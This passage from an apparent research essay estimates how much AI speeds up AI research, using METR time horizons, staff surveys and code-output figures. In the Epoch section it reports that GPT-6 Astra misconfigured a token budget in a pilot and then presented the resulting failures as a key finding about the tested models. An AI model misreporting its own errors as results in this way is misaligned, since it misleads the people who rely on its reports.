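The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about five months of progress at the current pace. Such an error therefore matters less for forecasts that use the trend than for an estimate of what AI can do today. However, the reanalysis could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could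 change the doubling time too.

### Tasks that require judgement

In November 2026 METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. METR added more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set.

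Some of the new tasks have no answer that a program can check. In one, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A benchmark that counted only useful designs would have shown no progress over that year.

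METR tested Opus 5.5 in September, before Anthropic released it. METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested how well Opus 5.5 reasons about conceptual arguments.

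Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model "remains far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". It also reports that the company's internal measures didn't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. METR drafted its own summary, but Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved it. METR also called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to determine whether the model had crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Tests of a finished model can help answer METR's first question, but they provide little evidence about the second, which depends on how Anthropic's staff had been working for months.

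### From a horizon to a delegable share

Suppose a laboratory's researchers spend 20% of their time on tasks that take less than an hour, 30% on tasks of 1 to 8 hours, 30% on tasks of 8 to 40 hours and 20% on longer ones. Suppose also AI succeeds at 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% of the tasks in these four groups, respectively. These figures are illustrative, since no laboratory has published such a breakdown. Multiplying each share of time by its success rate and adding the results gives the share of the work that AI can complete.

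| Task length | Share of work time | AI success rate | Work AI completes | If 80% reliability is required | If 95% reliability is required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 hour | 20% | 90% | 18% | 18% | 0% |
| 1 to 8 hours | 30% | 70% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 8 to 40 hours | 30% | 40% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Over 40 hours | 20% | 10% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 53% | 18% | 0% |

If the 53% of the work that AI does took people no time, researchers would have 47% of their old work left, and by Amdahl's law they would be about 2.1 times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights for labour and compute, the progress multiplier would be about 1.5.

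The last two columns assume that researchers delegate a kind of task only if AI succeeds at it often enough. This makes sense when a failure has serious consequences or is hard to notice. If researchers require 80% reliability, only the shortest tasks qualify, and the share of work they can delegate falls from 53% to 18%. No tasks qualify if they require 95%.

This rule is too strict if people can tell in advance which tasks AI will get right. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, about two-thirds of its successes came from tasks it completed every time. If this held for every row in the table, researchers who knew exactly which tasks those were could delegate about 35% of their work with almost no failures. Experienced users probably have some of this knowledge, so the share they could delegate at a 95% requirement could be anywhere from 0% to 35%.

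The delegable share grows much more slowly than the horizon. Typical tasks in each row are roughly six times as long as those in the row above, so a sixfold longer horizon would raise each success rate to about that of the row above. If the rate for the shortest tasks also rose to 97%, the delegable share would go from 53% to about 75%. The sixfold increase would take ten months if the horizon doubled every four months. By the same arithmetic, the researcher uplift would rise from 2.1 to about 4 and the progress multiplier from 1.5 to 2.2.

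### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Much real work isn't like this, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for a laboratory's real tasks were six times shorter than the benchmark figure, the success rates in the table would fall to about 70%, 40%, 10% and 2%, and the delegable share would be about 29%.

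In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it applies to its employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on work such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget (a limit on how much text they could generate), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models'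 abilities.

A model can score 65% without being able to take over 65% of the work, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. If only finished tasks count, as in the table, the share that AI can take over here is zero. But a partly correct draft can still save time if someone can repair it quickly.

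The test also leaves out tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. The remaining tasks are therefore ones that models still fail. They show that important parts of research work are still hard to automate, but not what share of the staff's time those parts take.

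### Context, long projects and failed attempts

METR times people who are unfamiliar with the projects they work on, so they take longer than someone who knows the project would. If a laboratory's own researchers would take a third as long, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to only four hours of their work. The breakdown in the table uses the researchers' own hours, so the benchmark's success rates at the same task lengths would be too high. A laboratory can partly make up for this by giving its agents documents, code and past results that neither METR's contractors nor the tested models had.

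The estimate also depends on what counts as one task. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem and the next step depends on what the person has already tried.

If the researchers could split all their longer tasks into pieces of 1 to 8 hours, AI would succeed at 70% of the pieces and the delegable share would rise from 53% to 74%. This requires someone to check each piece and redo the failures. An agent that had to complete ten such pieces in a row without help would finish the project less than 3% of the time, assuming its chances on each were independent. Splitting a project well also takes time, and the later pieces often aren't clear until someone has finished the earlier ones.

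Failed attempts also take time. Suppose instructing AI and checking its work takes 15% as long as doing the task by hand, whether or not the AI succeeds. Delegating tasks longer than 40 hours then isn't worthwhile, because AI completes only 10% of them. If the researchers delegate everything else and redo the failures themselves, the old week's work takes 61% as long as it used to. Their uplift is 1.6 instead of 2.1, and the progress multiplier is 1.3 instead of 1.5. If instructing and checking takes 30% as long as doing the task by hand, the uplift is only about 1.4.

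### Greenblatt's "8-hour AIs"

In September 2025 Greenblatt estimated a speedup more directly from a time horizon. Some people expected AI progress to accelerate sharply once models could fairly reliably do what a top engineer does in a day. Greenblatt considered "8-hour AIs", which would succeed about half the time at self-contained engineering jobs that take an AI company's staff a full day. Such jobs are probably harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length, so he assumed that an 8-hour AI would have a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks. At the pace of progress he assumed, the first 8-hour AI would arrive around the end of 2026.

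He guessed that these systems would make engineers about twice as productive, and thought a gain of more than fourfold was unlikely. People would still have to do the jobs that AI couldn't, keep each other informed, and work out why an agent had got stuck. Engineering is just one input to progress, so his central estimate was that 8-hour AIs would raise the overall pace by about 15%. He thought even a fourfold gain in engineering would raise it by at most about half. He gave a 15% chance that 8-hour AIs would more than double the overall pace. Roughly half of that chance came from AI helping in ways unlike an engineer's work, for example by producing much better training data.

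Mythos Preview reached the 16-hour horizon early, in the spring of 2026, and the speedup may also have been larger than Greenblatt thought. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, whereas METR estimated in its assessment of Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. This comparison is an imperfect test of the argument because METR's figure includes acceleration from every cause, and by October Anthropic probably had models well beyond an 8-hour AI.

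### People and AI working together

The table gives AI credit only for tasks it completes alone. In *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration*, Daniel Paleka argues that AI can speed up research it couldn't do alone. Paleka therefore objects to forecasting research progress from measures like METR's time horizons, which on this view provide little information about how fast a laboratory is accelerating.

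A project might take a researcher 50 hours, half of them spent writing code and monitoring experiments. If AI can complete the whole project alone only 10% of the time, the formula for the delegable share counts five of those hours as delegable. But if the same AI doubles the researcher's speed on the coding and monitoring, it saves 12.5 hours on every project like this.

Benchmarks also leave out some abilities that make AI a good research assistant. Paleka's list includes working out what a researcher meant by an incomplete instruction and learning over time what that person usually wants. METR's tasks come with full instructions and start afresh on each attempt, so they don't test either ability.

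The essay's title goes too far, though. An AI that can't finish a one-hour task alone needs constant attention, while one that can finish most eight-hour tasks lets a researcher start several and come back the next day. The horizon therefore gives some indication of how much people can delegate at a time, even within a joint project. Autonomous performance will also matter more as AI becomes able to complete most projects without help. Until then, trials like METR's fixed-task pilot are a better guide to joint speed, because they time the people and the AI together.

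## What researchers say about their own speedup

AI company staff are best placed to judge how much the newest models help AI research, because they use these models in their daily work, often before release. Surveying them costs little, and a company can do it within weeks of giving them a new model. Between late 2024 and spring 2026, the typical answer rose from about 1.1 to about 4, but the surveys asked about different quantities, so only part of that rise reflects better AI.

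| Date | Respondents | What they estimated | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | 4 researchers at leading AI companies | Their company's algorithmic progress | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users of Opus 4.5 at Anthropic | Their own productivity | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff using Opus 4.6 | Their own productivity | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
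| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic research staff using Mythos Preview | Their own output | Median about 4 |
| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers | The value of their work | Medians 1.4 to 2 |
| February to April 2026 | The same 349 workers | Their speed | Median 3 |

### The first surveys at AI companies

The AI Futures Project asked its four researchers for the "current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance", which is the progress multiplier. Most answered in November 2024. A fifth researcher later answered 2. The project thought even the lower answers were too high, because at least two respondents seemed to confuse faster researchers with faster progress. Its own estimate for December 2024 was 1.05.

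Anthropic asked its staff how much AI multiplied their own productivity. The median answer was 2x for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 2x again for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3x to 8x. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that coding models gave a total speedup of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier.

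Part of this gap exists because the figures measure different quantities. With Greenblatt's weights, a researcher uplift of 2 raises the overall pace by only about 30%. Amodei's figure is lower still, so either he thought his staff overestimated their gains or he expected those gains to matter less for the company's progress.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that technical staff estimated they were about four times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure was a geometric mean, and the answers varied widely. Anthropic later specified that the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output as without AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". The company expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because many respondents might not have thought carefully about the question or their own biases.

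### METR's survey of technical workers

METR ran a longer survey between February and April 2026. Its respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had programmed for 12 years and used AI agents for seven months.

One question asked about speed, and three asked about value in different ways:

- How many months would it have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
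- How many copies of the respondent, all without AI, would the team have to hire as a replacement?
- What fraction of the value of their work would remain without AI?

Respondents' answers to the first and third questions differed noticeably, though they should have been equivalent. If last month's work would have taken two months without AI, a month without AI should produce half as much value. METR also expected the number of copies to be higher than the number of months, since several people have to coordinate, but the answers didn't clearly show this. Respondents seem to have had a general sense that AI helped a lot, without knowing precisely how much.

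METR also asked one of the value questions about the year before and the year after. The median respondent estimated 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

METR's own employees estimated lower value than any other group. They may have been more accurate, because they knew that developers in METR's 2025 trial had thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down. They may also have overcorrected for that result, or their work may be the kind that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

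METR also looked closely at seven people who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described AI doing things for them that seemed to exceed what current agents can do. One respondent probably had agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value.

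The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which gives a rough check on the typical answers. It suggests that people find the tools very useful, but it is weak evidence on whether the right figure is 1.4 or 2, because employees don't receive most of the value they produce. METR also had to estimate the salaries with an AI model.

### Speed, value and "Cadillac tasks"

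The median gain in speed was higher than any of the median gains in value, as METR had expected. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, explain why with a model of someone who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks. AI changes the time that task $j$ takes from $t^0_j$ to $t^1_j$. The person used to do $x^0_j$ of each task and now does $x^1_j$. There are then two ways to measure the time saved:

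$$\text{old-task uplift} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j}, \qquad \text{new-task uplift} = \frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

Old-task uplift compares how long the tasks people did before AI take with and without it, and new-task uplift does the same for the tasks they do now. The gain in value lies between the two. It is at least as large as the old-task uplift because people could keep doing the old mix of tasks faster, and they change the mix only if they gain by it. It is no larger than the new-task uplift because nobody without AI would choose today's mix, since they could produce the same value in less time with a different one.

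The three figures can differ widely. In an example from METR, an engineer writes documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours by hand and one with AI. The engineer needs both, so the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. AI makes the tasks the engineer did in a day before AI go 1.7 times as fast and the tasks the engineer does in a day now go 3 times as fast, while the value of a day's work rises by a factor of 2.2. If a survey asks this engineer how much faster AI makes the work, 1.7 and 3 are both correct answers.

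The gap is largest for Cadillac tasks, which people do only because AI has made them quick. One of the note's two authors started using AI to build personal apps once Opus 4.5 could produce a working one on the first try. Each app now takes minutes instead of months. But he had done almost no personal programming before, which suggests the apps weren't worth much to him. Cunningham and Whitfill show that for tasks like these, new-task uplift can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

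A few such tasks can account for most of the speedup someone reports. Suppose someone spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't help with the rest. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks. METR expected many cases like this and was surprised that its respondents' answers for speed and value didn't differ more.

Some work at Anthropic fits the pattern. Anthropic found that 8.6% of its staff's Claude Code tasks were small fixes that people said they would usually put off. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but the company had never thought them worth four years of an engineer's time.

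The Mythos Preview poll was about projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded some of this. But Cadillac tasks also occur within projects. A researcher who would have studied the same question without AI might still make 20 charts with it instead of three, and count all 20 as output.

Transcripts of people's work with AI have the same problem. METR (2026) had a language model estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13. The author calls these figures a soft upper bound and believes the true gain is substantially lower.

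AI may also be worth much more than the hours it saves if it lets a researcher try an experiment that was previously out of reach. The inequalities also assume that people know where AI helps and divide their time accordingly. When they misjudge this, as many developers in METR's first trial did, their new mix of tasks can be worth less than the old one.

### Who answers, and about whose work

Only about 2% of the people METR invited by email responded to its survey, and METR found many of its other respondents through its professional network and on X. People with strong opinions about AI may have been more likely to take part. METR paid about 70% of the participants, which probably brought in some who would otherwise have ignored the invitation.

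Anthropic's early surveys had fewer than 20 respondents each, so two or three enthusiasts could noticeably raise the mean. The poll of 130 people is better in this respect, but METR describes it as a Slack poll, which people may answer in seconds. Employees of an AI company also have reasons to think well of its product. They chose to work there, many own shares, and a new model is partly their achievement.

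Anthropic's staff have better tools and more practice than most outsiders, so their higher answer isn't necessarily biased. Much of the difference may also come from how the questions were worded. METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents think about how long their current tasks would take without AI, which is closest to METR's own question about speed. If so, the fair comparison is between Anthropic's 4 and METR's 3, and Anthropic's staff had a stronger model.

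An employee's speed is only loosely related to the company's, because shared bottlenecks such as code review can slow a whole team. Employees' estimates of their own speedup can also miss some of AI's contribution, since agents may do useful research that no employee counts as their own output.

In Anthropic's first weeks with Mythos Preview, staff made several claims that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. When Anthropic investigated, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

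### Greenblatt's reply to the fourfold figure

In April 2026 Greenblatt responded to the Mythos Preview survey in an essay for Redwood Research. He thought it very unlikely that the model was as useful as having everyone at Anthropic work four times as fast. He guessed, with low confidence, that it was equivalent to people working about 1.55 times as fast across all work and 1.75 times as fast in research engineering. With his weights, the 1.55 figure implies an overall pace about 18% faster.

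He argued that people who believed the figure of 4 should change their forecasts a great deal. If he believed it, he would expect full automation of coding much sooner, and he would cut his median estimate of the time until AI matches human researchers across AI research as a whole from five years to two and a half. Most of that change would come from having to conclude that a model that quadrupled researchers' productivity was much more capable than he had thought, and therefore much closer to replacing them. Faster progress along the way would account for less of it.

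Anthropic estimated from the same figure that the overall progress multiplier was below 2, and that reaching 2 would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times as large. Greenblatt thought an uplift of about 5 would be enough, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8. If doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of 40, an uplift of 4 raises the pace by only about 30%, compared with 75% on Greenblatt's figures.

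Anthropic may believe that extra research labour adds very little when compute is limited. Or it may not take the 4 literally, and may mean only that answers to this survey would have to reach 40 before progress doubled. Greenblatt would accept the second explanation but wanted the company to say so. He also asked it to publish the survey's wording, how long people spent on it, and what its research leaders believed. Anthropic later described the method in its system card for Opus 4.7.

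Two corrections could account for most of the gap between 4 and 1.55. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5, and answers about speed in METR's survey were 1.5 to 2.1 times as high as answers about value. Dividing 4 by both factors gives a range of about 1.25 to 1.8. This may correct too much, because the two errors could overlap and people have had another year to learn how much AI helps them.

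Greenblatt's estimate isn't much easier to check than the survey. He based it partly on using the models and talking to Anthropic employees, and he believed well-informed employees would put the uplift closer to 1.5 than to 4. The employees were also judging how their work would have gone without AI.

### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic also asked the 16 people it surveyed about Opus 4.6 whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on their answers to argue that the model was not close to automating AI research.

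METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence for this. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 people thought the chance was 40% or zero.

The framing may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told staff in the survey's introduction that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially chose an answer higher than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. According to METR, one of the people it contacted had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted the missing answer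 as a negative one. Anthropic didn't follow up in the same way with people who gave low answers.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and the model's months of public use. It also objected to the reasoning, because AI could do all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction, and progress might then speed up enormously even if no model could replace a researcher.

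For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 people a similar question and didn't follow up. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. The larger poll produced the fourfold estimate at about the same time. The two results are compatible, because a tool can save people a lot of time without being able to do their jobs. But they give very different impressions of the model, and neither measures the speed of Anthropic's research.

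### Whether later evidence supports the answers

The estimates for early 2025 are the easiest to check because METR ran a trial at around that time. Respondents to METR's survey remembered an uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, close to what developers in the trial believed, although the trial measured a slowdown. People's impressions were therefore consistent, but their agreement doesn't show that they were accurate. The trial covered an unusual group of developers, however, and AI may have helped other people more.

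The fourfold answer is harder to judge. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, was on the expected trend in AI research and still well below the company's human engineers. This is slight evidence against a sudden jump in the spring, but Mythos Preview had had little time to contribute to its successor, and the expected trend may already have included some acceleration.

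By October 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, from all causes. Greenblatt's weights would imply a researcher uplift of about 5.3 if AI were responsible for the whole increase, and about 2.8 if it were responsible for half. Both are well above 1.55, which makes the large gains some people reported in March more plausible than they seemed at the time. But Anthropic's staff had newer models by October, so the uplift could have been 3 or 4 then and much lower in March.

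### What a better survey would ask

A good survey question would specify what respondents should compare, such as "Suppose your team had worked last month without any AI released after 2022, but with the same people and compute. How many months would it have needed to make equally valuable research progress?" Because the question is about the value of a team's progress, it avoids much of the confusion between finishing tasks quickly and doing useful work. The baseline year matters because people may forget how little the early assistants did. The AI Futures Project's survey and website used different baseline years, which made their figures hard to compare.

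A second question could ask how much faster the whole company's algorithmic progress was as a result, and ask respondents to explain how they got from their first answer to their second. Their explanations would show who had allowed for limited compute. The AI Futures Project said it would trust such answers more if it could leave out people who hadn't understood the difference between the two questions.

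METR and Greenblatt disagree somewhat about whom to ask. METR recommends managers and people who study productivity, since they see a whole team's work and may be less biased about their own work. Greenblatt would rather ask a few employees who understand the different kinds of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting than a representative sample. These employees would probably make fewer mistakes about the question, but they may know one another and have absorbed the same estimates. A company could report both groups separately, and an outside organisation could run the same survey at several companies.

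METR also proposes attaching real consequences to the question about money. Participants would say how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, and the researchers would then take it away from some of them at random. This would give participants a reason to answer carefully, and those who lost access could report how much they got done without it.

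## What laboratories' code output and internal tests imply

A company can count some of what its researchers produce instead of relying on their impressions. Anthropic published several such counts in *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 essay on how far AI already helps to build AI. In the second quarter of 2026, its average contributor merged eight times as many lines of code per day as before 2025. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the merged code.

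### Lines of code as a measure

Claude's share of the code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview. The 80% figure covers only code merged into production. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they also count scripts and experimental code.

The share alone is weak evidence of speed. Total output would be five times as high if people wrote the other 20% by hand at their old speed, but it might not rise at all if prompting and review took up all the time saved. In October 2025 Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code that has little value.

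Code output per person is more informative. At Anthropic it was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for lines of code. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is about as good now, though not all agree.

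The figure could also understate the gain. Researchers write many scripts for a single experiment and never merge them, so a count of merged lines leaves out some of the code that matters most for research.

Code output has also risen outside Anthropic, but apparently by less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied public AI projects from 224 organisations. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers went from commenting on each thousand lines to making less than half as many comments per thousand lines. The comparison with Anthropic is loose because Anthropic's figure is an average, and a few people running many agents could raise an average a lot.

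### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic also tests each new model on a small research engineering task. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

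Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already optimised the code for a company's main training runs, so much less room remains there, and the result doesn't mean that Anthropic's real training runs became 52 times as fast. It also doesn't mean that Claude is 13 times as good as a person. Successive improvements multiply, so it is more natural to count doublings. By that count, Claude went from 1.6 doublings to 5.7 in a year, compared with 2 for the person. Claude is clearly better than people at this task, but the task comes with a goal and a way to measure success.

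Claude's success rate on Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks had reached 76% by May. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

Anthropic also tested research judgement, using 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's answer better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

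Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher did badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next step was already strong, the models had a better suggestion only about 20% of the time. If these rates held generally, over two-thirds of researchers' decisions would have to be as poor as those in the first set for Mythos Preview's suggestion to be better more than half the time. The improvement between models is evidence of better judgement, but researchers who always followed Claude's advice would probably do worse.

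### From code output to researcher uplift

None of these figures measures researcher uplift, but in July 2026 Kwa tried to infer it from the eightfold rise in code. Kwa started by assuming that researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI, that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and that AI helps only with code.

The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas function, with code and other work as the two inputs. If $M$ is the growth in code output and $\beta$ is the share of time that people spent coding before AI, the researcher uplift is

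$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

In this version, researchers still spend half the week coding, so they produce eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else. The value of their work rises by a factor of about 2.8, the geometric mean of 8 and 1.

The estimate depends heavily on $\beta$. If researchers used to spend only a third of their time coding, the same formula gives an uplift of 2, and if they spent 70% it gives 4.3. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. Assuming that AI helps only with code makes the estimate too low. If AI also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift would be 3.2.

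### Why the elasticity hardly matters

Researchers may not keep coding for half the week once code takes less time to write. How they change their schedule depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, $\sigma$, which nobody has measured. An estimate that starts from the speed of coding is very sensitive to $\sigma$, but Kwa's barely depends on it because it starts from the amount of code people produced.

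| Elasticity σ | Coding uplift needed for 8 times the code | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* describes two effects that nearly cancel, leaving uplift close to 2.8 whether $\sigma$ is 0.5 or 2. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, researchers cut their coding from half the week to a sixth, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast for output to rise eightfold. Extra code helps them little, but they have 1.7 times as many hours for everything else. When $\sigma$ is 2, they code for most of the week, and part of the eightfold rise comes from those added coding hours, so AI has made coding only 4.8 times as fast. They do about a third as much other work as before, but the extra code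 largely makes up for it.

That the cancellation is so exact is partly luck. For values of $\sigma$ near 1, the change in uplift is approximately

$$\Delta \ln U \approx \beta(1-\beta)\left[\frac{(\ln M)^2}{2} - \ln M\right](\sigma - 1)$$

The term in square brackets is zero when $M$ is $e^2$, or about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure. If code output rose to 20 times its old level, elasticities between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0. The method will therefore become less precise if output keeps growing.

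The eightfold figure also limits how small $\sigma$ can be. Suppose $\sigma$ were 0, so that every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even with instantaneous coding, researchers could only double their other work by spending the whole week on it, and they would have no use for more than twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore rules out a $\sigma$ of 0. A $\sigma$ of 0.3 is possible but would mean that Anthropic's researchers code for less than an hour and a half of a 40-hour week. Kwa finds that implausibly low and considers a $\sigma$ of at least 0.5 reasonable.

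This argument assumes that people write code only when it is worth their time. Someone confident that research needs code and other work in nearly fixed proportions could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff are writing a lot of code they don't need.

### When AI helps less with important code

AI probably speeds up routine scripts more than the code that a large training run depends on. Kwa models this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work that can't easily replace each other. In the model, the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if AI makes low-stakes code 27 times as fast to write, it makes high-stakes code 3 times as fast.

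Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code. To produce eight times as many lines in total, they must now write about 12 times as much low-stakes code and 4 times as much high-stakes code. Because high-stakes code limits the value of low-stakes code, their total output is worth about 6.2 times as much, instead of 8 times. The square root of 6.2 gives an uplift of 2.5.

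The uplift is 2.3 if low-stakes code used to take up 90% of coding time and 2.7 if it took up 30%. Kwa considers shares outside this range implausible. A smaller share would require AI to speed up low-stakes code by a factor of more than 45, and a larger one would leave too little time for code review and large experiments.

### Reasons the estimate could be too high

AI might use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and their finished changes were 1.83 times as long when they could use AI (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code is now longer by the same factor for the same work, the eightfold rise in lines is a 4.4-fold rise in work done. Under the model of high-stakes and low-stakes code, this lowers the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

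Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the figure by much more than a factor of 2. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output stood at 2.5 times the old level, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones before, so the later growth from 2.5 to 8 times mostly has other causes. But Kwa admits that people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, and that unread code can become bloated.

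The later growth could also consist of code that works but has little value. Kwa's examples of such Cadillac tasks at METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. If half of Anthropic's merged lines were worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the eightfold rise in lines would be a 4.4-fold rise in value, about the same correction as for wordiness.

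If people use their time sensibly, such code has a minimum value. Someone who spends an hour with AI on something that would take 25 hours by hand must think the result is worth at least an hour of their usual work. The code is then worth at least 4% as much as the same quantity of ordinary code.

But people may not use their time sensibly. Writing code with agents can be more fun than planning an experiment, and developers in the 2025 trial couldn't tell that AI was slowing them down. Kwa expects this error to grow as AI gets faster, whereas wordiness should stay closer to a constant factor.

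The average also includes people who build products, because Anthropic counts anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months. If their output grew much faster than researchers', the eightfold figure overstates the change in research. The average could also have risen because occasional contributors stopped coding, though Kwa thinks this is unlikely.

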